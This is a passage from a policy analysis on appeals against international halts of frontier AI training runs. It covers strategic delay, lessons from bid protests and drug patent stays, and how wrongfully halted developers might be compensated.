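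Informed people can also start with very different expectations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic has already had something like a dispute over a trigger finding. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of its report, which Brinsa describes, gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

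METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. A model can therefore meet a trigger without being very dangerous yet. In an appeal, a reviewer might conclude that a halt was probably correct and still think that letting the run continue was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

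A company's own account of its risks cannot replace outside review. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with imprecise questions. A reviewer who received only such a report on day 62 would have little basis for a numerical estimate.

METR saw much more in the autumn, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety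 and capabilities.

A treaty could give its reviewer stronger rights than METR has. The developer would have to show the reviewer all relevant evidence in confidence, and the reviewer would publish its conclusion with a list of what it had to leave out, as METR did. If the developer refused to share some of the evidence, the reviewer could assume that the missing evidence supported the halt. METR depends on companies for future access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could put that access at risk. A reviewer with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about losing access.

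Evaluators who already worked inside the company could save weeks, because they would know by day 60 where the relevant records were. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If the evaluators' own tests led to the halt, though, the reviewer should use them as witnesses, since they would otherwise be judging their own work.

Repeating the decisive test is probably the quickest way to improve the estimate. Suppose one frontier run in five has the dangerous ability on day 60, and the test flags 90% of the models that have it and 10% of those that do not. Out of 100 runs, it would flag 18 dangerous models and eight harmless ones. A halt based on this test alone would have a 31% chance of being wrong, close to the 30% in the main example.

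If a second, independent test also flags the model, the chance of error falls to about 5%. If the second test clears it, the chance rises to 80%. The reviewer can therefore learn a great deal from a single repeat within a few days, but only if the second test does not share the faults of the first. Running the same questions again would mostly reproduce the same mistake.

Past appeals would eventually help show how often halts are mistaken, but there will be none at first and few for years. If reviewers had annulled four of the first ten halts, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Developers would also be more likely to appeal against weak halts than strong ones, so the share annulled on appeal would overstate the error rate for halts in general. The American aviation authority's emergency orders mostly held up, but its inspectors apply rules that are much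 better established than tests of AI models.

A reviewer who cannot estimate the chance that the halt is wrong can still work out how high that chance must be to justify suspending it. Under the original assumptions of a $2 billion loss and a $10 trillion catastrophe, if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the reviewer should suspend the halt only if it is more than 83% likely to be wrong. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, the threshold falls to 33%. The reviewer then only has to decide whether the developer's evidence meets the threshold, which is easier in the first week of an appeal than deciding whether the chance of error is 40% or 50%.

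## Whether appeals would be used to gain time

However, if an appeal automatically suspends the halt, a developer has a reason to file one even when it expects to lose. Two American laws let a company pause an official decision just by filing a challenge or lawsuit, and they give some evidence of how companies respond to that incentive.

### What an appeal is worth

A developer can estimate the value of an appeal as

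*v* × *T* + *q* × *W* − *c*

If the halt stays in force during an appeal, a developer gains from appealing only if it has a real chance of winning and winning is worth enough to justify the cost. If an appeal automatically suspends the halt, the developer benefits from each day of suspension, even if the appeal is hopeless.

Suppose an appeal in the 100-day run takes 60 days. The developer files on day 60, finishes training on day 100 and receives the ruling on day 120, so the halt never takes effect. Only 40 days count towards *T*, because the run ends before the last 20 days of the suspension. If a day of training is worth $5 million, roughly the cost of leaving the chips idle, and the appeal costs $10 million, a developer with no chance of winning still gains $190 million.

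If the halt had stayed in force, the same hopeless appeal would have cost the developer $10 million. But if winning were worth $1 billion, any chance of success above 1% would justify the expense. Reviewers should therefore expect weak appeals under either rule. These appeals would waste their time, but would allow extra training only if they suspended the halt.

Automatic suspension also gives a developer a reason to make the appeal last until day 100. The developer could ask for more time to prepare, propose new experts or contest the reviewer's jurisdiction. Similarly, in Qatar's aviation dispute, the governments whose appeals had suspended the ruling against them wanted at least six months to write their first pleading.

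### Court cases outlast training runs

The hypothetical run is probably shorter than a typical frontier run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that started later could use better chips and algorithms. Its central estimate is that frontier runs will reach that limit in May 2027, which implies that they will last about seven and a half months in December 2026.

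These figures are rough. Epoch AI's data cover 38 models, and its range for the longest sensible run is 6 to 14 months. A forum post, *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, argues that two assumptions behind this limit are false, but it also finds that past runs were consistent with every version of the limit except the shortest.

Even so, court proceedings usually last longer, as some of the cases in earlier sections show.

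| Training run or case | Approximate length in months |
|---|---|
| The hypothetical run | 3 |
| A frontier run in December 2026, on Epoch AI's trend | 7.5 |
| EU General Court: ByteDance, expedited | 8 |
| WTO panel: American steel tariffs, from the panel's creation to its report | 13 |
| ICJ: the aviation appeals against Qatar | 24 |
| EU General Court: Amazon | 28 |
| ICJ: the pulp mills | 47 |

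If the issuing body halted a seven-and-a-half-month run as far through as the hypothetical run, three months of training would remain. ByteDance's case took more than twice that long, even though it was expedited. A judge might make an interim order within weeks, but someone would have to persuade the judge to do so.

The developer could also speed up its training by adding chips in the middle of the run, which Epoch AI thinks is possible with some engineering effort. If the hypothetical developer doubled its chips to 200,000 after appealing, it would complete the remaining 4 million chip-days in 20 days, and a ruling that took 20 days would come too late. Any treaty that suspends halts during appeals should therefore limit how much computing power the developer can use in the meantime and how many days it can train.

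### Protests over government contracts

A company that loses a competition for an American federal contract can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The protest usually stops work under the new contract until GAO resolves it. If the protester held the previous contract, it may keep doing the work and getting paid in the meantime. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports a feeling in the market, "whether true or not", that these incumbents protest to extend their revenue.

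Congress asked for a study of military contracts after similar complaints. *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements* (Arena, Persons and colleagues, 2018), from the American policy institute RAND, analyses 11,459 filings at GAO between 2008 and 2016 and draws on interviews with military officials, trade associations and lawyers. The officials commonly believed that incumbents were more likely to protest, sometimes to get a temporary contract or to gain time to move their staff to other work.

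Companies protested fewer than 0.3% of contracts. The number of protests rose steadily over the period while spending on contracts fell by more than 30%. In 41% of filings the company got some relief, either because GAO ruled in its favour or because the agency agreed to correct its decision. This share stayed stable as the number of protests rose, so Arena and colleagues doubt that companies had begun filing more baseless ones.

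The data on incumbents come from 476 filings from 2015 and 2016, matched largely by hand with a commercial database. Incumbents filed 23% of the protests in this sample and 37% of those over task orders, which are orders for particular work under an existing contract. This fits the suspicion that they want to keep the work. But incumbents got relief in 71% of their protests over task orders, compared with 42% for other companies. The figure for incumbents is based on only about 30 protests, and the sample leans towards large contracts. Still, incumbents, who have the most to gain from delay, do not seem to have brought weaker cases.

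Protests also prolonged incumbents' work less often than would be expected if incumbents filed them to gain time. Agencies extended an existing contract or signed a temporary one in about 13% of the protested procurements that the researchers could check, and they did so no more often when the protester was the incumbent.

In more recent figures, which cover all federal agencies, there is no sign that automatic suspension leads to ever more challenges. Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*, a law firm's summary, reports that filings fell by 39% between 2016 and fiscal 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025), companies filed 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025. GAO ruled for the protester in 53 of the 380 cases it decided on the merits, or 14%. If voluntary corrections by agencies are included, protesters got some relief 52% of the time.

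The system's speed probably helps by limiting what a hopeless protest can gain. In the RAND data, half of the protests ended within 30 days, and those that GAO decided on the merits took 90 to 100 days. GAO reported in November 2026 that it had met its 100-day limit for every protest in the past fiscal year. But it had extended the deadlines of pending cases by up to 43 days because a government shutdown had closed it from 1 October to 12 November 2025. If an AI reviewer closed for that long while a halt was suspended, the hypothetical run could finish before anyone began reviewing the appeal.

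Protesters can also go to the US Court of Federal Claims, where filing a case does not automatically stop the contract. That court received 475 protests over military contracts between January 2008 and May 2017, a small fraction of GAO's total. The lack of an automatic stay may not explain the difference, because the court also requires companies to hire a lawyer, and the government usually agrees to hold off on the contract anyway.

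An AI developer would have more reason to abuse an appeal than most of these contractors. Large contractors told the RAND team that they consider the ill will a protest might cause, since they depend on the same government for future work. A developer would also have to deal with the issuing body again, but it might accept some ill will to finish a frontier model.

### Patents and the 30-month stay

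A US law on generic drugs shows what companies may do when delay is worth much more. Since 1984, a generic manufacturer that wants to sell a copy of a patented drug before the patent expires has had to declare that the patent is invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe it. If the brand-name company sues within 45 days, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally can't approve the copy for 30 months, unless a court rules for the generic manufacturer sooner. The brand-name company gets this delay by suing, before any judge has looked at the patent.

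The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, had already brought cases against drug companies for agreements that took advantage of the law. In a study published in July 2002, the FTC examined whether such agreements were isolated and whether companies could use the stay to keep generics off the market. The study covered 104 drugs whose patents generic manufacturers had challenged.

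The FTC later told Congress that brand-name companies had sued the first generic applicant over 72% of the drugs. The generic manufacturer won 73% of the cases that courts had decided. So brand-name companies often got months or years of protection to which their patents did not entitle them.

Some brand-name drug companies got more than one stay by listing an additional patent with the FDA after a generic manufacturer had applied. As the FTC explains, the generic manufacturer then had to make a new declaration about that patent. If the brand-name company sued again within 45 days, another 30-month stay began.

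The FTC (2002) identified eight instances of this, with extra delays of 4 to 40 months, and recommended allowing only one stay. Eight is a small number, but a few more months without competition can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the maker of a popular drug.

The FTC's chairman presented the findings to the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2003, in *Testimony of The Honorable Timothy J. Muris* (Muris, 2003). That December, Congress largely limited brand-name companies to one stay per generic application by allowing stays only for patents they had listed before the generic manufacturer applied. Congress kept the length of the stay at 30 months. The FTC had found that trial courts took about 25 months on average to decide these cases, so a single stay lasted roughly as long as a lawsuit.

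The later patents are better evidence of abuse than the first lawsuits. A company that believes in its patent would probably sue with or without a stay, but listing another patent once a competitor has applied looks more like an attempt to get another stay. A halted developer could try something similar by changing its training plan slightly after losing an appeal, then appealing again when the issuing body halted the revised run.

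### Why success rates do not measure abuse

The drug companies lost most of their decided cases and the contractors got relief in about half of theirs, but this difference does not show that the drug companies abused the law and the contractors did not. A company can lose a case it brought in good faith, and a brand-name company with a 27% chance of protecting a very profitable drug has a good reason to sue even if it gains nothing from the delay. The 73% figure also leaves out settled cases, which may have been stronger or weaker than the rest.

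A high success rate for protests can be misleading too. An agency may correct a minor mistake just to end a protest so that its contract can proceed. A company with a sound complaint may still have filed it mainly for the delay.

Suppose the issuing body halts ten training runs and is right about seven of them. All ten developers appeal because an appeal suspends the halt, which benefits them even if they lose. The reviewers make no mistakes and annul three halts, so 30% of the appeals succeed, which seems a reasonable rate. By then, the seven developers whose halts were justified have finished training. The success rate would be the same if all ten had sincerely believed in their appeals, so it is not evidence of whether developers appealed to gain time.

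The timing of appeals and withdrawals could help show whether developers appeal to gain time. If many withdrew their appeals shortly after training ended, they were probably appealing for that reason. Developers with a few weeks of training left might also appeal more often than those who had just begun, since a short suspension of the halt would let them finish. The issuing body should record how much training remained at each appeal and withdrawal, because it will need several years of this data to draw a conclusion.

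Some developers would file weak appeals to get information rather than to gain time. Companies told the RAND researchers that they sometimes protested to get documents because the government had not properly explained why they lost. The US Air Force has begun to show the relevant documents to a losing company's outside lawyers before the company files a protest. Arena and colleagues report that the lawyers often advise against protesting after they see the documents. This is another reason to give a developer the evidence along with the halt.

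### Making delay less profitable

Treaty drafters who want automatic suspension could require a reviewer's permission first. The reviewer would take a few days to decide whether the appeal was arguable, and the halt would stay in force unless it was. This would stop appeals that came too late or made no legal sense, but few others, because tests of AI models are so easy to dispute that most developers could raise an arguable objection. The reviewer would also have to examine the evidence in each appeal. Arena and colleagues found some statistical differences between types of protest but could not use them to predict how a given case would end.

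A treaty could also require the developer to pay a deposit, which it would lose if the appeal failed. In the example, the delay is worth $190 million after legal costs. Leaving aside what winning is worth, a deposit of $250 million would make the appeal unprofitable for a developer with less than about a 24% chance of success. But this result depends heavily on how much a day of delay is worth. The earlier assumption that a 90-day halt costs $2 billion implies about $22 million a day, or nearly $900 million for 40 days. At that value, the same deposit would deter nobody. A deposit large enough to deter Google might also be impossible for a start-up to raise, however good its case.

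Another option is to charge only for hopeless appeals. Congress adopted a version of this for military contracts in section 875 of a defence law that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to Bean, Kinney & Korman's *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA*. The section applies to incumbent contractors that keep working under an extended or temporary contract while the Government Accountability Office (GAO) considers their protest. As *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* explains, the Defense Department can withhold up to 5% of what it owes them for that period. They lose the money if GAO dismisses the protest for lacking any reasonable legal or factual basis.

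A charge of 5% would hardly deter a halted developer from appealing. If the 40 days of training were worth $200 million, the developer would pay $10 million and still gain $180 million after legal costs. To deter the appeal, a charge would have to take away the whole gain, and even then a developer could avoid it by finding one respectable argument about the tests.

Allowing one suspension per dispute, as in the drug reform, would be more useful. The treaty would have to define a dispute broadly enough that a developer could not start a new one by renaming the run or slightly changing its data. One way is to treat every model trained from the same checkpoint as part of the same dispute. The rule should also cover appeals to other courts. On average, about half of the military protests at the Court of Federal Claims mentioned GAO in their case summaries, and the share was rising, which suggests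 that many companies had already protested at GAO. Even a single suspension would be enough for the hypothetical developer, which needs only 40 days.

The suspension could instead end on a fixed date. If it lasted 15 days, the halt would resume on day 75 with 25 days of training left, and a ruling on day 120 could still prevent the developer from finishing the model. A hopeless appeal would then gain the developer $65 million instead of $190 million, and the developer would have no reason to prolong the case after day 75. However, if it doubled its chips, it would complete 3 million of the remaining 4 million chip-days by day 75, so the treaty would also need to limit computing.

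The treaty should set an end date for the suspension itself, as well as a deadline for the ruling. A government shutdown can extend a reviewer's deadline, and governments at the WTO have appealed to a court that has no judges. Bid protests can also delay a procurement for longer than the review is allowed to take. In the 73 procurements where Arena and colleagues could measure a delay, the median was five months, even though GAO has to finish its review within about three.

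All these measures either raise the cost of an appeal or shorten the suspension. It may be better to make each day of suspension worth less to a developer that expects to lose. The developer could keep training, but inspectors would control the new weights, nobody could use them before the ruling, and the developer would have to delete them if it lost. A developer that could rent out its chips for $5 million a day would then give up $200 million over a 40-day hopeless appeal, for weights it expected to delete. A developer with a strong case would expect to keep its progress. This would discourage weak appeals without anyone having to judge them in advance, although it would not remove the risk of theft.

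### Sound appeals and slow officials

Any measure that discourages unsound appeals will discourage some sound ones too. Suppose 100 developers appeal and 30 of the appeals are sound. A permission stage that rejects 60% of the unsound appeals and 10% of the sound ones would stop 42 developers from training during an unsound appeal, but it would also deny suspension of the halt to three developers with sound appeals. That might be acceptable if the three could still have a full hearing while the halt stayed in force. If refusing permission ended the appeal altogether, those three halts would become permanent after a review of only a few days.

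The errors would probably affect small companies most. At GAO, where a company can represent itself, small businesses succeed less often than large ones, and GAO more often dismisses their protests as legally insufficient. At the Court of Federal Claims, which requires a lawyer, RAND found no difference between small and large companies. Some small businesses may therefore have presented good complaints badly to GAO. A quick permission stage for AI appeals could reject a start-up's appeal for the same reason, so the treaty might have to include funding for start-ups' lawyers and technical experts.

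Financial penalties can also penalise the wrong companies. Bartolanzo and Dolman warn in *The 5 Percent Squeeze* that section 875 could disproportionately discourage legitimate protests. The law penalises only incumbents, the group that did best in RAND's small sample of protests over task orders. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO objected to shifting costs by fixed benchmarks without examining each case, because this "would not result in an equitable distribution of costs".

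Keeping the halt in force during an appeal removes the developer's reason to delay, but it leaves the body that issued it with little reason to hurry. Its officials could send their evidence late, request extensions or order another round of tests.

Delay by officials is a problem in contract cases. Agencies took an average of 37 days to complete the official record for the Court of Federal Claims. But the median was 17 days, and a few cases took more than a year, often because the agency had to change the record. A 37-day wait would use up nearly all the time the hypothetical developer needs to finish its run.

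GAO's procedure gives agencies a reason to correct mistakes early. An agency has 30 days to answer a protest, and if it corrects its mistake before then, it usually doesn't have to pay the protester's costs. Nearly all corrections in the RAND data came within 40 days. A body that issued a weak halt might similarly withdraw it early if defending it to the end would cost more.

Under the drug law, a court can shorten or lengthen the 30-month stay if either company doesn't reasonably cooperate in speeding up the case. A reviewer of an AI halt could likewise extend the halt for each day the developer withheld evidence. If the body that issued the halt was late, charging it about $5 million a day for the developer's idle chips would put pressure on its officials without restarting the training run.

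## Whether money can make good a wrongful halt

A treaty could also compensate developers for more than official delay. A developer would stop training when ordered and, if the final ruling found the halt wrongful, receive money for all the time it had lost. This would protect the public during the appeal and give the developer a reason to appeal even if the ruling came too late to save its schedule.

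The promise of compensation would also make it harder to get a halt lifted early, because a recoverable loss seldom counts as irreparable. A developer that accepted those terms would therefore depend on being paid.

### Orders that private companies obtain

Courts often stop a company from selling a product before the trial, at a competitor's request. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Compensating wrongly restrained defendants in pharmaceutical patent cases* explains that the judge has to decide without time to consider carefully whether the competitor's patent is valid. Many countries therefore make the competitor compensate the company if it turns out that sales should not have been stopped.

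Germany has one of the strictest versions. Section 945 of its Code of Civil Procedure (in English on WIPO Lex) requires a party that obtained an injunction to compensate the other side if the order proves "unfounded from the start". The other side does not have to prove carelessness.

Lawyers can still argue about what "unfounded" means. In a German case translated by the University of Texas School of Law, a creditor had a debtor's assets seized because of a fear that later proved groundless. One argument was that the creditor owed nothing because a careful person would have shared the fear at the time. The opposing argument was that liability under section 945 does not depend on fault.

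Many training halts would raise disputes over whether later evidence can make a halt wrongful. Suppose a test on day 60 indicates that a model can help design a pathogen, the issuing body orders a halt, and a better test on day 75 shows that the model cannot. The halt was reasonable when ordered, but the developer has lost 15 days. A treaty that promised compensation for wrongful halts would have to specify whether it covers this case.

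Since the first half of the 19th century, English courts have required private applicants for an interim injunction to promise to cover the other side's losses if the court later decides that they should. The UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc and others* (2013) explains that a court will ordinarily order an inquiry into the losses after a wrongly granted freezing order, even if the applicant was not at fault. But the court can refuse if the other side's own conduct would make payment unfair.

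The promise can also cover third parties' losses. In one case from the early 1980s, a freezing order on a ship's cargo and fuel might have blocked part of a Welsh port, so the applicant had to promise to cover the port authority's lost income. A data centre operator could be in a similar position if inspectors sealed a hall used by several customers.

EU law leaves more to each country. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bayer v Richter Gedeon* (2019) concerned two companies that had started selling contraceptives in Hungary while Bayer's patent application was pending. Bayer got the patent and an injunction, which a higher court set aside less than two months later. The patent later proved invalid. The Court held that Hungary could still refuse compensation to companies that had failed to avoid their own losses, as long as the judge considered all the circumstances, including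 whether Bayer had abused the procedure. The Court worried that automatic liability would discourage patent holders from seeking protection.

Five years later the Court accepted a stricter rule from Finland. Mylan had won two public tenders to supply a generic HIV drug, and Gilead obtained an injunction that kept the drug off the market from December 2017 to April 2019. A court then annulled the certificate Gilead had relied on, and Mylan claimed about €2.4 million. Finnish law makes the party that obtained the injunction pay even if it was not at fault, but lets the judge reduce the amount if the other party contributed to its own loss. In *Mylan AB contre Gilead Sciences Finland Oy* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union found this balanced, because Gilead had been able to stop Mylan without conclusive proof of infringement and Mylan could then claim its losses without proving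 fault.

This is probably the best legal argument for compensating a halted developer regardless of who was to blame. The issuing body would also act before anyone had conclusive proof, and the developer would bear the cost of that uncertainty. But the Court allowed strict liability without requiring it. The patent law blog Comparative Patent Remedies (2024) reports that one commentator, Miquel Montaña, finds the two rulings hard to reconcile.

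Some countries require the applicant to provide security, meaning money or a guarantee deposited in advance. Comparative Patent Remedies notes that in the United States, the defendant cannot recover more than the applicant's bond. So when Judge Lin asked Anthropic for a bond of $100, she effectively limited the government to recovering that amount if a higher court later found her injunction wrong.

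### Why public authorities seldom pay

The English rule changes when the applicant is a public authority. In December 2010 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, obtained a court order freezing the assets of a company it accused of promoting shares without authorisation. Barclays, which held six of the company's accounts, wanted the regulator to promise to cover losses to third parties. The UK Supreme Court held that an authority performing a public duty does not generally have to make that promise. The regulator still had to pay the bank's reasonable costs of complying with the order.

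The court relied partly on a case from the 1970s, in which the British government sought an injunction to enforce price limits on Hoffmann-La Roche's tranquillisers. Lord Diplock reasoned that the government had a duty to enforce the law and that taxpayers would pay any compensation. Lord Wilberforce dissented, arguing that if the limits proved invalid, the National Health Service would have bought the drugs too cheaply in the meantime and the government would have profited from its own mistake.

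His objection would apply to some training halts too. If an international body wrongly stopped one country's leading developer, rivals in other member states could win its customers. Their governments would collect more tax and might gain a strategic advantage, so it seems fair for them to bear part of the loss.

EU institutions must pay damages for some unlawful decisions, but the test is demanding. According to Arnold & Porter's *Schneider Electric v Commission* (2007), the decisive question is whether the institution "manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of its discretionary power". The company must also show that the error directly caused its loss.

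Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, had acquired 98.7% of its competitor Legrand when the European Commission prohibited the merger in October 2001. The Commission then ordered Schneider to sell Legrand. A year after the prohibition, the EU's lower court annulled both decisions, partly because the Commission had violated Schneider's right to defend itself. Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion in damages.

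In 2007 the Court of First Instance awarded Schneider its costs in the reopened merger review and two-thirds of what it had lost by selling Legrand at a reduced price. According to Svetlicinii's *Damages for Schneider Electric* (2008), this was the first time an EU court had awarded damages in a merger case. Two years later the Court of Justice set aside the larger part of the award, which covered the loss on the sale. It held that Schneider had caused that loss, because it could still have cancelled the sale after the prohibition was annulled (Court of Justice of the European Communities, *The Court sets aside the judgment of the Court of First Instance*, 2009). Cancelling would have cost Schneider €180 million, but the Court attributed that risk to the contract Schneider had signed.

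Schneider recovered only its costs in the reopened review. A later order, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, set these at €50,000, or one euro for every €34,000 it had claimed.

UPS did even worse. In January 2013 the Commission prohibited it from buying the delivery company TNT. The EU's lower court annulled the prohibition in March 2017 because the Commission had not shown UPS the final version of an economic model it relied on. By then FedEx had bought TNT with the Commission's approval. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2023) sets out UPS's claim for €1.742 billion, which was mainly for €1.638 billion in savings it had expected from the merger, plus €131 million for a fee it paid TNT when the deal failed.

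UPS received nothing and had to pay the Commission's costs. The judges accepted that withholding the model was a serious breach, but not that it had caused the losses. As soon as UPS learned that a prohibition was coming, it announced that it was abandoning the merger, and it never made another offer. It had also agreed to the termination fee voluntarily. UPS argued that it had at least lost a chance to complete the merger, but raised this too late.

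A halted developer could easily make the same mistake as UPS. If it abandoned the day-60 checkpoint and started a smaller model, or sold its chips to pay its staff, the issuing body could argue that the developer had caused its own loss. The treaty should therefore let a developer take reasonable steps to limit its losses without giving up its claim.

Proving a serious breach would be difficult too. UPS also complained that the Commission's economic model used a non-standard method and untested assumptions, but the lower court did not consider these faults serious enough for damages. A developer with similar complaints about a capability test would probably lose under the same standard, unless the body that issued the halt had withheld the results.

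These cases also cast doubt on the EU judges' view that a later claim for damages can repair a financial loss. Schneider and UPS both won their challenges but recovered almost nothing in damages. If an AI treaty followed the EU's approach to both suspension and damages, a wrongly halted developer would probably have to wait for the ruling and then bear most of the loss itself.

### Ships stopped by mistake

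States are more generous to ships. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a warship to board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, for example. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss, even if the boarding was reasonable. The Convention has a similar rule for ships that a state pursues from its own waters and stops without justification.

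ITLOS applied the rule on pursuit in the case of the Saiga, a tanker that supplied fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinea arrested the ship in October 1997, held it for about four months and took its cargo. ITLOS's *Tribunal awards US $2,123,357 as compensation for arrest and detention of vessel* (1999) reports that the judges found for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, where the ship was registered, by 18 votes to two. Guinea also had to pay interest on the award.

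Most of the losses in this case were easy to price, such as the cargo, the repairs and the income from hiring out the ship. Saint Vincent also claimed that the arrest had cost it registration fees from other shipowners, but it received nothing for them because it had no evidence that registrations had fallen. Similarly, a halted developer could value its idle chips at market prices, but the loss of customers it might have won would be harder to prove.

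### Immunity and small budgets

Guinea is a state, so another state could sue it, but an international body is usually immune from lawsuits in national courts. The United Nations relied on this immunity after its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an outbreak that killed about 10,000 people. It declared the victims' claims "not receivable" in 2013, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016.

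A treaty can create liability without removing that immunity, by naming a tribunal to hear claims against the body. For example, mining companies can claim damages from the International Seabed Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. But a company has to prove a wrongful act, so it might recover nothing if the mistake was reasonable.

Winning such a claim would not help if the body had no money. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has had a regular budget of somewhat over €400 million a year. The invented developer's chips alone would lose $432 million to $648 million in a 90-day halt. A body with a similar budget could therefore spend a whole year's money compensating one developer for a wrongful halt, and it would still need to pay its inspectors.

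### Idle chips and a lost lead

The cost of idle chips is a reasonable minimum for compensation. At the midpoint of the earlier price range, 100,000 chips cost $6 million a day, or $540 million over 90 days. Inspectors could count the chips, and their price could be taken from the rental market. If the reviewer had let the developer use some of the chips to serve customers, the developer should receive less.

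This minimum of $540 million would cover only 27% of the $2 billion in total harm that the earlier example estimated for a wrongful 90-day halt. Most of the rest is the value of releasing a model before competitors catch up, and estimates of that value could differ enormously.

Suppose the developer claims that its model would have been the best on the market. The issuing body might accept a 20% chance of this and $200 million in extra income for one month, an expected loss of $40 million. The developer might claim an 80% chance and $1 billion a month for four months, an expected loss of $3.2 billion. Neither estimate is absurd, but the second is 80 times the first.

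Some of this uncertainty would disappear with time. A developer that won its appeal could finish the model, and the tribunal could then see how good it was and compare it with models rivals released during the halt. But the tribunal would still have to guess how many customers would have chosen the model three months earlier, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

Computing power might repair a lost lead better than money. If the reviewer annulled the halt after 20 days, and the developer then received another 100,000 chips under the treaty, it could complete its remaining 4 million chip-days in 20 days and finish on day 100, as planned. The extra chips would cost $120 million, on top of $120 million for the chips left idle during the halt. After a 90-day halt, the same extra chips would still leave the developer 70 days late.

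This calculation assumes that the chips are available and that training speeds up in proportion, which it might not. It also makes sense only if the reviewer found the model safe to finish. Otherwise the compensation would speed up the run that the halt was meant to stop.

Money would do less for people outside the case. If a halt delayed a medicine, paying the developer would not help the patients who needed it.

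### Harm that no developer could pay for

The argument for paying developers after a wrongful halt depends on money being better able to make up for that mistake than for wrongly letting training continue. Member states could compensate a developer for most of the time it lost. If continued training led to a catastrophe, the developer could pay for only a small part of the damage, and no payment could make up for the deaths.

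The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause can lose no more than their assets, so they tend to take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since much of it would cover losses they would never have to pay.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion would save $2 billion by finishing its model during the appeal, but there is a 0.1% chance that the model causes a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times what the developer would save. Because the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, its own expected liability is only $1 billion, so it would still gain by continuing. A catastrophe would probably also destroy much of the company's value, leaving even less for the victims.

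The difference largely disappears for smaller disasters. The same developer could pay for $10 billion of damage from a cyberattack, so the threat of liability might make it careful enough. Shavell's argument therefore supports keeping a halt in force mainly when the finding that triggered it concerns a harm, such as an engineered pandemic, that would far exceed the developer's assets.

A start-up could also suffer a loss that later payment would not repair. If it ran out of money on day 90, compensation on day 150 would go to its creditors. The treaty could let such a company draw part of its compensation each month during the appeal and repay it if the appeal failed. Some companies would never repay the money, but the total lost would be small compared with the cost of halting a large developer.

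### A fund with fixed daily rates

If the issuing body had to pay for its own mistakes, it might become too cautious. If a 90-day halt had a 30% chance of being wrongful, the expected compensation for idle chips would be $162 million, about a third of a $500 million budget. The body's director might wait for stronger evidence while the training continued. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* describes the same concern about British regulators, which might not bring cases in the public interest if losing put public funds at risk.

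A fund paid for by the member states would remove much of this pressure. If the reviewer found the halt wrongful, the fund would pay a fixed daily rate for each idle chip, whether or not anyone at the issuing body had made a mistake. Germany similarly compensates people held in custody before an acquittal. In 2020 it raised the fixed payment to €75 a day, in addition to proven financial losses, and the person does not have to show that the judge was wrong to order detention.

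The cost would depend mostly on how quickly the reviewer worked. If the issuing body halted five runs of this size a year and 30% of the halts were wrongful, the fund would pay about $180 million a year with 20-day reviews and $810 million with 90-day reviews. Across 10 million chips in the member states, that would be $18 or $81 a chip each year, less than half a percent of the cost of renting one for a year.

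Members should pay this as a regular levy. If they had to contribute after each wrongful halt, they could press the issuing body to avoid expensive cases, and the body might become timid again. A regular levy would also prevent a government from withholding its share over a ruling it disliked.

The daily rate should be slightly below the market price of computing, so that a developer never earns more from a halt than from working. It should apply only to chips that the order keeps idle. A developer that hid its training run or withheld test data should receive less, much as Finnish judges reduce compensation for a company that contributed to its own loss.

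Compensation is harder to decide when the reviewer annulled the halt only on procedural grounds. If the developer's model really was above the trigger level, the issuing body could have ordered the same halt properly, and the developer would have lost the same time. The fund could then pay the developer's legal costs but not compensate it for idle chips. But the issuing body would then risk very little by withholding evidence, so the reviewer would need another way to penalise the body for doing so.

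The issuing body could pay that penalty and the charge for late evidence from its own budget. It would then pay for delay and secrecy, which its officials can control, while the fund would pay for honest mistakes about what a model could do. If a member state had obtained the halt with evidence it knew to be false, the fund could pay the developer first and then recover the money from that state.
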